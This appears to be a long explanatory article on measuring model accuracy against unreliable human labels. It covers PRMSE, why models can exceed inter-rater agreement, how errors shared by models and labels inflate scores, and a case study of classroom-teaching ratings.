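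Similar PRMSE values had different consequences for students. On the short test, stretching the scores lowered PRMSE to 0.68 and left 98.7% of students in the same level, while shifting the scores upwards lowered it to 0.66 and left 92.2% in the same level. Casabianca and colleagues suggest 0.70 as a possible minimum, below which a programme should have other evidence that the scores are sound. Between 0.70 and roughly 0.95, they would weigh how much the automated score contributes to the total and what is at stake for the student. All of this comes from one task that the software scored unusually well, so 0.70 is better read as a starting point than as an established limit. ETS's general guidance, *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2022), also covers PRMSE.

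Large language models have since made automated scoring available to schools that could not have built their own systems. In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) consider what evidence would justify using such models in high-stakes tests. Part of the models' appeal there is that nobody has to design text features by hand.

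Outside ETS, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, reported PRMSE and quadratic weighted kappa for four commercial models that graded answers from Massachusetts state tests. In mathematics, GPT-5 had a PRMSE of 0.946 and a kappa of 0.951. Human raters on those tests correlate at 0.95 or higher, so there was little rater error to correct. The two measures diverged on reading comprehension, where Claude Sonnet 4 had a PRMSE of 0.941 and a kappa of 0.890, while GPT-5 Mini had a PRMSE of 0.295 and a kappa of 0.564. They diverged partly because PRMSE is a share of variance and kappa behaves like a correlation. The reading figures are based on only 113 and 110 responses, so small differences in PRMSE mean little, but the difference between these two models is large enough to hold despite considerable error.

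Systematic rater bias may be a bigger problem than random error in programmes that mix human and automated scoring. In *Revisiting Reliability with Human and Machine Learning Raters*, Xiao, Patz and Wilson (2026) examined such programmes with a statistical model that allows for differences between raters. They found that most of the error in the resulting estimates came from systematic rater bias rather than random inconsistency in the machine. PRMSE subtracts only random error, so any bias the human raters share stays in the true scores used to evaluate the model.

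## Why supervised models can agree with raters better than raters agree with each other

Supervised models, which learn from examples that people have labelled, often agree with a rater more closely than a second rater does. When errors are independent, a model only has to be more accurate than a typical single rater to achieve this. Agreement between human raters is therefore not the highest score a model can reach, although many researchers treat it that way. If two people give the same answer on only 75% of items, a model can still agree with one of them on more than 75%.

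Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, quote six papers, some by prominent researchers, that state the belief that agreement between annotators sets an upper limit on machine performance. Resnik and Lin, for example, wrote that human agreement "defines the upper limit on our ability to measure automated performance". Boguslav and Cohen and a professional literature search service both looked for a source that established the claim, but neither found one, and none of the papers making the claim cited any.

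The belief that inter-annotator agreement limits model performance can lead researchers to waste labelled data. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, give the example of SimLex-999, a popular set of word pairs rated for similarity. Its creators collected new ratings because they thought older sets were exhausted once models had reached the level of human agreement on them.

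### The threshold

Suppose that two interchangeable raters correlate at ρ, and that their errors are unrelated to each other and to the model's output. Then ρ is the reliability of one rater's labels, and by the attenuation formula

Cor(model, rater) = c × √ρ

where c is the model's correlation with the true score. A second rater correlates with the first at ρ. The model agrees with a rater more closely than another rater does when c√ρ > ρ, which simplifies to c > √ρ.

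The threshold √ρ is also a single rater's correlation with the true score. Comparing two raters involves two sets of rater errors, each of which multiplies the correlation by √ρ, so the raters correlate at √ρ × √ρ = ρ. Comparing a model with a rater involves only one set, so even a perfect model correlates with a single rater at only √ρ.

| Correlation between raters (ρ) | True-score correlation a model must exceed (√ρ) | Correlation with a rater for a model with c = 0.85 |
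|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Only the raters differ between rows, yet the model in the last column beats human agreement in the first three and falls short in the fourth. Where raters agree poorly, as they do on the quality of classroom teaching, the threshold for beating human agreement is low. At ρ = 0.2, a model needs to account for just over a fifth of the variance in true scores.

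Loukina and colleagues' simulated scoring systems fit this rule. When raters correlated with each other at 0.65, the "low" systems agreed with the raters slightly less than the raters agreed with each other, and the "medium" systems agreed with them more.

With two classes, the threshold is the raters' own accuracy. Let each rater be right with probability q, above one half, and let the model be right with probability a, with all errors independent. By the earlier formulas for two classes, the share of items on which the model matches a rater exceeds the share on which two raters match by

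(a − q)(2q − 1)

which is positive exactly when a > q. Raters who are each right 80% of the time match each other on 68% of items. A model that is right 85% of the time matches a rater on 71%, and a perfect model on 80%. If the classes are equally common, kappa is 0.36 between the two raters and 0.60 between the perfect model and a rater, so the square-root rule holds for kappa as well.

### How a model becomes more accurate than its raters

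A supervised model can be right more often than the people whose labels it learned from. Suppose a training set contains 200 similar insults, each labelled by a different person who is right with probability 0.8. About 160 of the insults will have the correct label. A model that learns the most common label for this kind of text will be right about all 200. It draws on 200 people's judgements, while the second rater in an agreement study contributes one. When raters give scores on a scale, their individual errors average out in the same way.

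If the model cannot detect a difference between two texts that deserve different labels, it averages over that difference as well as over rater error, which lowers its correlation with the true score. The model agrees with raters better than they agree with each other only if missed distinctions lower its correlation with the true score less than error lowers a single rater's.

*Transcendence* (2024) proves a related result for generative models. It considers an expert who usually gives one of the best answers but sometimes picks an answer at random. A model that imitated the expert exactly would pick at random just as often. Lowering the model's temperature makes it favour its most probable outputs, and at a low enough temperature it outperforms the expert. A single expert is enough, because the errors cancel across items. For several experts, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds the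 condition that their errors be uncorrelated. If most of them make the same mistake about a kind of text, that mistake becomes the most probable answer.

### What beating human agreement proves

If errors are independent, a model that exceeds human agreement tracks the true score better than one randomly chosen rater. It may still be worse than a small panel. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

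reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The square root of this is the panel's correlation with the true score. At ρ = 0.3, one rater correlates with the true score at 0.55, two raters at 0.68, three at 0.75 and five at 0.83. A model at 0.70 does better than one rater and slightly better than a panel of two, but worse than a panel of three or more. Similarly, with two classes, the model that was right 85% of the time did better than single raters who were right 80% of the time, but a majority of three such raters is right 89.6% of the time.

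A model can exceed the human level even more easily when researchers score it against the average of several raters but define the human level as the agreement between two single raters. At ρ = 0.3, a model's correlation with a five-rater average is 0.83c, which exceeds 0.3 once c passes 0.36. A model with c just above 0.36 would appear to beat human agreement while tracking the true score much less well than any one of the raters.

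Raters also differ in skill, and their average agreement doesn't show how good the best one is. Suppose that an expert correlates with the true score at 0.9 and two novices at 0.5 each. The three pairs of raters then correlate at 0.38 on average. A model that correlates with the true score at 0.7 correlates with the three raters at 0.44 on average, so it exceeds human agreement even though the expert is far better than the model.

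Because correlation ignores errors of scale, a model can also beat human agreement while marking every essay one level too low.

Finally, a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other because it takes a middle position. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared human raters with language models used as judges of answers. Kappa averaged 0.801 between people and reached about 0.81 between the human raters and the highest-agreeing models. *Judge's Verdict* suggests that the models may filter out human mistakes, or that they may follow the majority and miss distinctions that lead careful people to disagree. Agreement figures cannot show which is right, because in both cases an average view is closer to each rater than other raters tend to be. The models' lead is also small compared with what may be possible, since a judge that tracked the true score perfectly would reach about 0.89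 if kappa behaves like a correlation here.

### Systems that passed the supposed ceiling

Boguslav and Cohen asked a search service for published systems that had scored higher than the agreement between raters. The service found six papers among about 100 candidates, four of them biomedical, covering 20 systems in total. The median agreement between raters was 0.75, and the median system score was 0.84. One system detected deception in recordings of real trials, a task on which kappa between people ranged from 0.01 to 0.20.

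The 20 systems disprove the claim of a ceiling, but they do not show how often systems exceed human agreement, because they came from a search for counterexamples. Most of the comparisons also compare a system's F1 with an agreement coefficient, and the two are equivalent only when chance agreement is near zero, as when raters mark phrases in running text. The most convincing case is a competition to extract timelines from clinical notes, where many systems matched or exceeded the agreement between two raters, and a few exceeded the agreement between the raters and the adjudicator who settled the gold labels.

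Boguslav and Cohen argue that these results are not noise, because human agreement and system scores rise together across the 20 systems, with a rank correlation of 0.81. This argument is weak because selecting only pairs in which the second number exceeds the first tends to produce a correlation even if the numbers are unrelated. When Boguslav and Cohen included the systems that scored below human agreement, the correlation fell to 0.51.

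Richie and colleagues tested the claim with simulations in which they controlled the raters' errors. In their first experiment, each item had one feature, drawn from a normal distribution. Two raters with the same tendencies labelled items positive or negative, and were more likely to choose positive when the feature was higher. One rater labelled the first half of 1,000 training items and the other labelled the second half. The team trained a logistic regression on these labels and compared its output with both raters' labels on 100 new items. They repeated this 100 times.

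The raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16 (F1 0.58), and the model agreed with them at 0.35 (F1 0.67). By the square-root rule, nothing could agree with these raters at much above 0.40, so the model was close to the real ceiling. Because the two raters were simulated in the same way, they could equally be one person labelling the test items twice, so a model can also agree with a rater more closely than the rater agrees with their own earlier labels.

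The second experiment made the task harder for the model. Richie and colleagues varied how consistently the raters applied their judgement and how far apart their thresholds for a positive label were. They also let the raters use a second feature that the model did not have, and in half of the conditions they added random variation to the model's answers. They ran 400 simulations for each of the 54 combinations.

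The model agreed with the raters better than they agreed with each other in 46 of the 54 combinations. In all eight exceptions the model was missing a feature, and in seven of them its answers were also noisy. In the eighth, the raters were highly consistent, shared the same threshold and relied heavily on the missing feature. The model also beat human agreement in the combination that Richie and colleagues considered realistic, in which the raters had a kappa of 0.61 and slightly different thresholds, and the model was missing a minor feature.

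The model's lead over human agreement grew as the raters' thresholds moved apart, because it learned a threshold between them and so was closer to each rater than they were to each other. But if only one rater had applied the instructions correctly, the model would have mislabeled many borderline items and still exceeded human agreement.

Richie and colleagues suggest several reasons why the belief that agreement between raters limits model performance lasted. The belief makes existing models look as good as possible, and for decades most language models missed so much that they did fall short of human agreement. Agreement also predicts model performance, even though it doesn't limit it. Across the first set of simulations, the two correlated at 0.48, because raters who happened to make fewer errors agreed more with each other and with the model.

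Systems now exceed human agreement in other fields too. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, added human raters to a ranking of automatic measures of translation quality. The best of these measures often ranked level with or above the human raters.

### A simulated human as the limit

The performance of a single simulated rater can also be mistaken for a ceiling. In *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels*, Foley (2018) simulated a human classifier on 343 web pages that several people had rated for controversy. Foley made two random draws from each page's labels, using one as the prediction and the other as the correct answer, and repeated this 10,000 times. The measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random controversial page above a random uncontroversial one. The simulated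 human had a median AUC of 0.852, with 90% of runs between 0.818 and 0.884. The best published classifier scored 0.856.

Foley concluded that the dataset was exhausted and that researchers should doubt any higher score. The simulation supports only the narrower conclusion that, with so few pages and such noisy labels, a gain of one or two points could easily be chance. A classifier that tracked the average judgement well could score higher than a single simulated rater and actually be better. The supposed limit also depends on how one simulates the rater. When Foley used the average of each page's labels as the correct answer, as earlier work on the dataset had done, the simulated rater scored 0.890. When he flipped labels at the overall rate of disagreement, it scored 0.639.

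### French essays with many raters

The fairest comparison scores both the model and individual raters against the judgement of a large panel. In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026) had the data to do this. They trained eight kinds of model on 27,683 essays from the *Test de connaissance du français*, a French proficiency exam. Each essay had one of six levels, from A1 for beginners to C2. All the models used CamemBERT, a French language model, and most combined it with measured features of the text, such as the number of errors.

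The gold labels for these essays came largely from two raters. Between 9 and 55 people rated each of the 961 essays in a second test set. For each essay, Wilkens and colleagues picked two of these raters at random and scored their ratings against the panel's level. The table compares the raters with the best model, which fed the text features and CamemBERT's probability for each level into a second classifier.

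| Measure | Model, two-rater labels | Raters, two-rater labels | Model, panel labels | First rater, panel labels | Second rater, panel labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Within one level | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
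| Rank correlation | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

Against the panel, the best model beat both raters on all seven measures. The other three models reported for this test, each used on its own, trailed the second rater on kappa and exact agreement. On the two-rater labels, the raters had appeared better on almost every measure, mainly because their own scores had helped to set the gold labels. Yet the raters' kappa with each other was only 0.40, below the model's 0.50 with those gold labels. The model could therefore appear well behind people or already past the "ceiling" on the same essays, depending on the comparison.

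The panel result is good evidence that the model agrees with the panel at least as well as a single rater does. The comparison slightly favoured the humans, because each rater contributed up to about a tenth of the panel's verdict. But the model's lead over the second rater in exact agreement was only two points, while the two randomly drawn raters differed by six. The exam also has two people rate every essay, and if one rater correlates with the panel at 0.92, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that the average of two would correlate at about 0.96, above the model's 0.93.

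Wilkens and colleagues warn against calling the models superhuman. They found texts that people placed at B1 for their fluency and syntax but the model placed at A1 because of spelling mistakes. In one, the candidate had written *mont sanc* for *mon sac* ("my bag"). A model can make fewer errors than a rater on average and still make errors that a rater would not. The exam's organisers now use automated scoring alongside human raters, who can also spot essays that are off topic.

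### "Superhuman" scores on leaderboards

Public leaderboards made the comparison between models and people famous, but their evidence is weaker. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined the human baselines on language understanding benchmarks. By then, the human baseline ranked 23rd on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and 8th on its harder successor, SuperGLUE. It ranked 30th on SQuAD 2.0, which tests reading comprehension. The best systems beat the human score on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks.

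Declerck and colleagues found that people and systems had usually answered different sets of questions in SuperGLUE. Only three of its ten tasks had human answers for the whole test set. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the human score of 89.0% came from 100 of the 3,245 items. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about six points at 95% confidence, so the best system's score of 92.4% does not show that it was better than people.

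The human baselines also mixed scores for single raters with scores for panels. For most tasks, SuperGLUE's human score was a majority vote, often of five people. For WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it was the average of individual scores, 80.0%. No leading system beat even this average. A majority vote of five such raters would be right about 94% of the time if their errors were independent. On SQuAD 1.1, the human score came from comparing one person's answer with the others', and the best system beat it by 8.3 points. On SQuAD 2.0, where the human answer was a majority vote, the lead was 4.1 points, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

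Pay and training varied as well. Workers earned about $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD, a reading task, and $23.75 on the six tasks for which SuperGLUE's creators measured the human baseline themselves. MultiRC's creators did not report the pay for their reading task, on which humans scored 81.8. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may explain some of the weak human scores, but they did not run an experiment to test this.

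The gold labels also contained errors. In one MultiRC question about what affects an object's motion, "Mass of the object" is labeled correct and "The object's mass" incorrect. WiC's creators took its sentences from dictionaries and similar resources, assuming that these examples separate a word's senses clearly. To check this, Declerck and colleagues showed six WiC items to 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen. The majority disagreed with the gold label on three of the six. Six items are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that adding raters would not necessarily raise the human score, because a majority can agree on an answer that is labeled wrong.

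As Declerck and colleagues themselves say, these criticisms undermine the claim that the systems were superhuman but don't show that people were better. For a fair test, researchers would need to give people and systems the same items, check the gold labels, state whether the human score comes from individuals or a panel, and run a formal statistical test of the difference.

These scores are now out of date. ChatGPT scored below the human baseline on several SuperGLUE tasks in early 2023, but it belongs to a much older generation of models. At that time, systems solved 54.2% of the problems in MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, while people solved 87%. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) lists five models that score between 98.2% and 99.2% on MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), GLUE could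 separate leading models for only about two years. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, could do so for about four years, and models passed its estimated expert score of 89.8% in late 2024.

Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 benchmarks, including GLUE, SuperGLUE, SQuAD 2.0, RACE and BoolQ, and found that 29 could barely separate the best models. Forty had documented quality problems, a category that includes wrong labels. They left human baselines out of their definition of a saturated benchmark, partly because researchers measure those baselines inconsistently.

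Declerck and colleagues describe an earlier study of GLUE in which Nangia and Bowman kept only the items on which all five raters agreed. This shifted the comparison between people and systems in people's favour by more than three points on average. On some tasks, the systems scored lower on these clear items than on the full test set, which included ambiguous and mislabelled ones. Random label error would have made the systems score higher on the clear items. They had probably learned quirks shared by the training and test labels, a problem that better human baselines would not fix.

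## How errors shared by model and labels raise scores

Random label error lowers a model's score because the model cannot predict it. Other label errors follow a pattern that a model can learn, and the model scores higher by repeating them. This gain can outweigh the loss from random error, in which case the usual corrections move the score further from its true value.

### The effect on correlation

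The attenuation formula assumes that the model's output M is unrelated to the rater's error E. Without that assumption, the covariance between model and label has a second term:

Cov(M, H) = Cov(M, T) + Cov(M, E)

Put the model's scores and the labels on a standard scale with a variance of 1. The true scores then have variance ρ, the reliability of the labels, and the errors have variance 1 − ρ. Hence

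Cor(M, H) = Cor(M, T) × √ρ + Cor(M, E) × √(1 − ρ)

The second term is credit for reproducing rater error, and its weight grows as the labels become less reliable.

If labels have a reliability of 0.3, and a model correlates at 0.4 with the true score and at 0.3 with the rater's error, its correlation with the labels is 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.84 = 0.47. More than half of that comes from errors it shares with the rater. The model tracks the true score worse than a single rater does, since a rater's correlation with the true score is √0.3 = 0.55. Yet it appears to beat human agreement, because two raters correlate at only 0.30.

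Correcting for unreliable labels inflates the score further. Dividing 0.47 by √0.3 gives a disattenuated correlation of 0.86, more than twice the true value. PRMSE, which also removes only random error, would come to 0.74 if the developers had scaled the model's scores to fit the labels as closely as possible. Its true value would be about −0.05, meaning the model's predictions would be slightly worse than giving every item the average score.

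### One score, two possible accuracies

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, show with a simple example that an accuracy score has the same weakness. Suppose 90% of the labels in a two-class test set are correct, and a model matches the labels on 90% of the items. At least two very different models fit that result:

| Per 100 items | Where the label is right (90) | Where the label is wrong (10) | Score against the labels | True accuracy |
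|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | right on 90 | right on 10 | 90% | 100% |
| Model B | right on 80, wrong on 10 | wrong on 10 | 90% | 80% |

Let e be the share of wrong labels and s the share of items on which model and label are both wrong. With two classes, the observed accuracy includes these shared mistakes, so both are right on a share (observed accuracy − s). The model is also right on a share (e − s), where only the label is wrong. Adding the two gives

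true accuracy = observed accuracy + e − 2s

An evaluator can measure observed accuracy and often estimate e. But s depends on whether the model fails on the same items as the labels, which can't be determined from those two numbers, so every correction needs an assumption about s. Lam and Stork assume independent errors, and their correction would raise both models in the table to 100%. Resnick and colleagues consider that assumption generally unsafe.

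Unlike random error, shared error can also reverse a ranking. On these labels, a model with a true accuracy of 95% and errors independent of the label errors would score 86%, four points below Model B.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they judge a new diagnostic test against an imperfect one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) gives a constructed example with blood culture, which misses about half of typhoid cases. In the example, blood culture detects 50 of 100 typhoid patients and a new test detects 80. If the two tests miss patients independently, the new test detects 40 of the 50 patients found by blood culture, which gives the correct sensitivity of 80%. If their errors correlate at 0.4, it detects 48 of the 50 and appears to be 96% sensitive. In 16 real comparisons, tests for the bacterium's DNA had a pooled sensitivity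 of 96% against blood culture. Researchers cannot tell from that figure alone whether the DNA tests find nearly every patient or miss a fifth of them.

Statistical corrections have not solved the problem in medicine either. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tried several on simulated data, and all performed poorly when the errors of the test and the reference were related.

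### Errors of some raters and errors of all raters

Whether anyone can detect a shared error depends on how many raters make it. Suppose one rater, who marks long essays too high, supplied both the training and the test labels for an essay-scoring model. The model learns this habit, which raises its agreement with that rater. A second rater without the habit gets no such increase, so the model agrees with the first rater more closely than the second rater does. Scoring the model against the second rater reveals the error. In the example with a reliability of 0.3, the model's correlation would fall from 0.47 with the first rater to 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22 with the second, below the 0.30 between the two raters.

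Suppose that every rater marks long essays too high. This length bonus affects all the labels, so it also raises agreement between raters. Let 0.3 of the variance in the labels come from essay quality, 0.2 from the bonus (unrelated to quality), and 0.5 from random error. Two raters then correlate at 0.5. A model that measures quality perfectly and ignores length correlates with a rater at √0.3 ≈ 0.55, while one that also reproduces the bonus reaches √0.5 ≈ 0.71. Correcting for reliability raises these correlations to 0.77 and 1.00.

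No statistic computed from these ratings alone can reveal the bias, so detecting it takes evidence from outside the group. The raters would agree just as closely, and the biased model would score just as well, if the bonus did not exist and quality accounted for half of the variance. Likewise, if everyone who rated classroom teaching shared a racial bias, their ratings alone could not reveal it.

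Reidsma and Carletta simulated such a habit in the second half of their experiment. Their artificial rater overused the least common of five labels instead of making random errors. A neural network trained on these labels learned to overuse that label too, and at low kappa it scored higher against the corrupted labels than against the correct ones. This inflation appeared only below a kappa of about 0.55 when the input feature was a very strong guide to the correct label. It could appear even at a kappa above 0.8 when the feature was a weak guide, because a network with little real signal to learn gets more of its score from the habit.

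They also suggest a test for patterns in the errors, which takes only the items on which two raters disagree and checks whether one rater's label predicts the other's. If one rater often labels rhetorical questions as yes/no questions and the other does not, that pair of labels will recur. The test has to allow for the fact that two labels on a disagreed item always differ, which by itself creates some association. It finds only differences in habit, because a habit that both raters share produces agreement, and the test excludes items on which they agree.

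### How errors come to be shared

The simplest way for a model and its test labels to share errors is for the same raters to label both the training and test data. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, examined three datasets in which the annotators also wrote the examples. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, a BERT model's accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower on questions from annotators absent from the training data than on a random test set of the same size. The lower scores do not seem to be due to harder questions, because when the team moved a small share of a productive annotator's questions into the training data, accuracy on that annotator's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points. MNLI, which had far more annotators and examples, showed little effect.

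Much of the drop on OpenBookQA probably reflects the annotators' writing habits, so it overstates the effect that shared labelling errors would have where raters judge other people's texts. Geva and colleagues propose taking test items from annotators who contributed nothing to the training set, which works for both writing habits and shared labelling errors.

Raters and models can also follow the same misleading surface feature without seeing each other's labels. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a test item about business etiquette in Japan whose preferred answer falsely says that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. They attribute the label to an automatic judge that favoured long answers. A model with the same preference would gain a point for choosing that answer.

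A third route is benchmark contamination, where test items end up in a model's training data and the model can memorise the gold labels, including the wrong ones. Keeping one benchmark's items out of the training data doesn't always prevent this, because developers often build new benchmarks from old ones. Land and Bikel found reasoning errors from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, repeated unchanged in later benchmarks.

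A model and its labels can also share errors when a language model writes the labels. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models. Errors in MMLU's labels may explain part of the overlap, because two models that correctly answer a mislabelled question count as making the same mistake. Wrong labels account for a larger share of apparent errors in more accurate models.

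When one model's answers serve as gold labels, the errors it shares with weaker models inflate their scores. Suppose the labelling model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a second model answers 70% correctly, all of them questions that the first also gets right. If the second model gives the same wrong answer as the first on 60% of the questions that the first gets wrong, it scores 76% instead of 70%. Kim and colleagues found such inflation among models less accurate than the labelling model, especially those from the same company as the labelling model. Models more accurate than the labelling model scored too low.

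Training one model on another's output has a similar effect. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how strongly a language model acting as judge favours models trained on text that it or a related model wrote. The bias averaged 23.6% when the judge had written the training text, 8.9% when another model from the same series had, and 2.8% when a related model from a different series had.

The problem remains when people review a model's labels. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from community conversations. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by a language model. In the main comparison, five people in each group labelled each of 200 excerpts about health and vaccination, choosing from 20 themes, and a majority vote determined the final labels. GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 against the unaided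 labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1's score rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79.

Agreement between the workers rose too. The share of GPT-4's labels chosen by all five workers rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the interface highlighted them in advance. An evaluator who saw only the assisted labels would have judged the model better and the raters more reliable. Some of the change may be real improvement, since a suggestion can point out a theme that a reader missed. The experiment had no expert labels to distinguish this from uncritical acceptance. Either way, GPT-4's score of 0.79 partly measures its influence on the people who labelled the test set.

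### A reward model that agreed with wrong labels

A reward model is trained to score answers by how much people would prefer them, and developers use it to train other language models. Land and Bikel tested six reward models and 108 other models on seven benchmarks, and used the pattern of the models' answers to flag labels that were probably wrong. On the preference benchmarks, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the flagged labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for the other reward models.

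Land and Bikel flagged labels that the stronger models tended to reject, so strong models' low agreement with those labels is partly a result of the selection method. But the method does not explain why one reward model agreed with them twice as often as its peers, which makes the comparison between reward models more informative. If 5% of a benchmark's labels were wrong, the extra agreement would add about two points to that model's score.

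The result does not show how the model came to share the errors. Its developers trained it on 40 million pairs of answers drawn from public collections, which may have included benchmark items. They may also have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks, or it may rely on the same surface features as whoever made the labels. The developers had not released the training data, so Land and Bikel could not check it for overlap. They treat high agreement with wrong labels as a reason to investigate a model, not as proof of contamination.

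### Seven raters who judged research questions

Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, ran a pilot with five language models and two human raters, a non-expert involved in the project and a professional annotation team. Each model and human rater used the abstracts of later papers to judge 90 research questions, deciding whether astronomers had answered each question, partly addressed it, posed it without an answer or ignored it.

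| Raters compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Non-expert and professional team | 0.17 |
| Professional team and each of the five models | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Non-expert and each of the five models | −0.03 to 0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 0.71 |

The highest figure is misleading because GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo hardly ever used the label "answered" and so had fewer ways to disagree. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which come from different companies, used all the labels and still agreed at 0.60. A developer who compared these two models would have found more than three times as much agreement as there was between the two human raters.

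Two models can agree because both are accurate or because they share errors. A rough calculation suggests that accuracy alone doesn't explain the agreement here. If kappa behaves like a correlation and all errors are independent, each model would correlate with the true label at √0.60 = 0.77, and each human rater at √0.17 = 0.41. Models and people should then agree at about 0.77 × 0.41 = 0.32, but both models reached only 0.21 with the professional team and 0.02 with the non-expert. The models therefore seem to apply the categories in a way that the people do not, although 90 items leave a wide margin of error.

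The pilot cannot show whose reading is correct. Mao concludes that the categories are too loosely defined, because two careful people could not apply them consistently. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels made by people and AI, accounts for this uncertainty by treating agreement as evidence both for a correct label and for a shared bias. It updates the two explanations together as new judgements arrive.

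### Checking for shared errors

The most direct check is to score the model on items whose labels are known to be wrong. Suppose a model scores 90% on a two-class test, and experts who review a random sample of 500 items find 50 wrong labels. If the model reproduced 30 of the 50, then s is 30 / 500 = 0.06, and the formula gives a true accuracy of 0.90 + 0.10 − 0.12 = 88%. If it reproduced only five, its true accuracy is 98%. When a model reproduces half of the wrong labels, the two effects cancel and the observed score equals the true accuracy.

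The experts also need to review items on which the model and the label agree. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), the team reviewed only the 31 items on which GPT-4o disagreed with the labels, and found that the annotators had been wrong on 13. Counting GPT-4o's answers to these 13 as correct would raise its accuracy to 91%, but the team called that conclusion premature because the annotators might also have been wrong where the model agreed with them. Reviewing only disagreements treats s as zero, so it can raise a model's score but never lower it.

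Once experts have confirmed a set of wrong labels, evaluators can also use it to check later models for contamination. Even a model that never saw the test labels will reproduce some of the wrong ones, since labels are more often wrong on hard items, where models also make more mistakes. An evaluator should therefore compare each model with others of similar accuracy.

A second check is to score the model against labels from an independent source. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, one language model wrote the training and test items and their labels. A second pass by the same model removed items where its answer changed, but could not remove mistakes it made both times. A model from another family, shown only the texts and the answer options, gave a different label for 37 of the 1,065 test items. The classifier's answer matched the original label on about 22 of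 these items and the new label on about 12. Its accuracy was 86.9% on the original labels and 85.9% on the new ones, so labelling errors that the two language models did not share can have inflated the score only slightly.

A new source of labels reveals only errors that it does not make itself. Language models often choose the same wrong answer, so a second model is a weaker check than people who have not seen any model's output. People from the same group as the original raters may also share those raters' biases. In some fields, later events supply the answer. Resnick and colleagues mention biopsies that confirm or rule out a tumour seen on a scan, and investigations that settle whether a flagged transaction was fraud.

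## A worked case: rating the quality of classroom teaching

Public schools in the United States have observers rate teachers' lessons to help teachers improve and to inform decisions about their careers. Even expert observers often disagree. Hardy (2025), in *All that Glitters*, used such ratings to study what a standard evaluation misses when labels are unreliable. On every item of the rubric, models trained on the ratings agreed with raters better than raters agreed with each other. When Hardy applied five further measures to the same ratings, some of that success disappeared.

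### Lessons, raters and models

The data come from the National Center for Teacher Effectiveness, whose researchers filmed fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons over three years. The recordings cover 317 teachers in about 50 schools, with an average of just over five lessons per teacher. Raters scored each seven-and-a-half-minute segment from 1 to 3 on 13 items of a rubric called Mathematical Quality of Instruction. The items include how well the teacher explains ideas and how thoroughly the teacher deals with students' mistakes.

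The organisers recruited 63 raters with a background in mathematics, required them to pass a certification exam and held meetings every two weeks to keep their standards aligned. At least two of them rated each lesson. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain their poor agreement.

Hardy compared the human ratings with ratings from two groups of models. One group was five encoders, language models that turn text into numbers for classification instead of writing text. Hardy trained them on the transcripts and human ratings and tested them on whole lessons held out from training. The five share nearly the same design, differing mainly in the ready-made sentence representations they build on and in how they were trained. None had information about who was speaking, because Hardy wanted to imitate a recording from a single classroom microphone. The same pool of raters supplied the training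 and test labels, so the encoders could learn any habit those raters shared.

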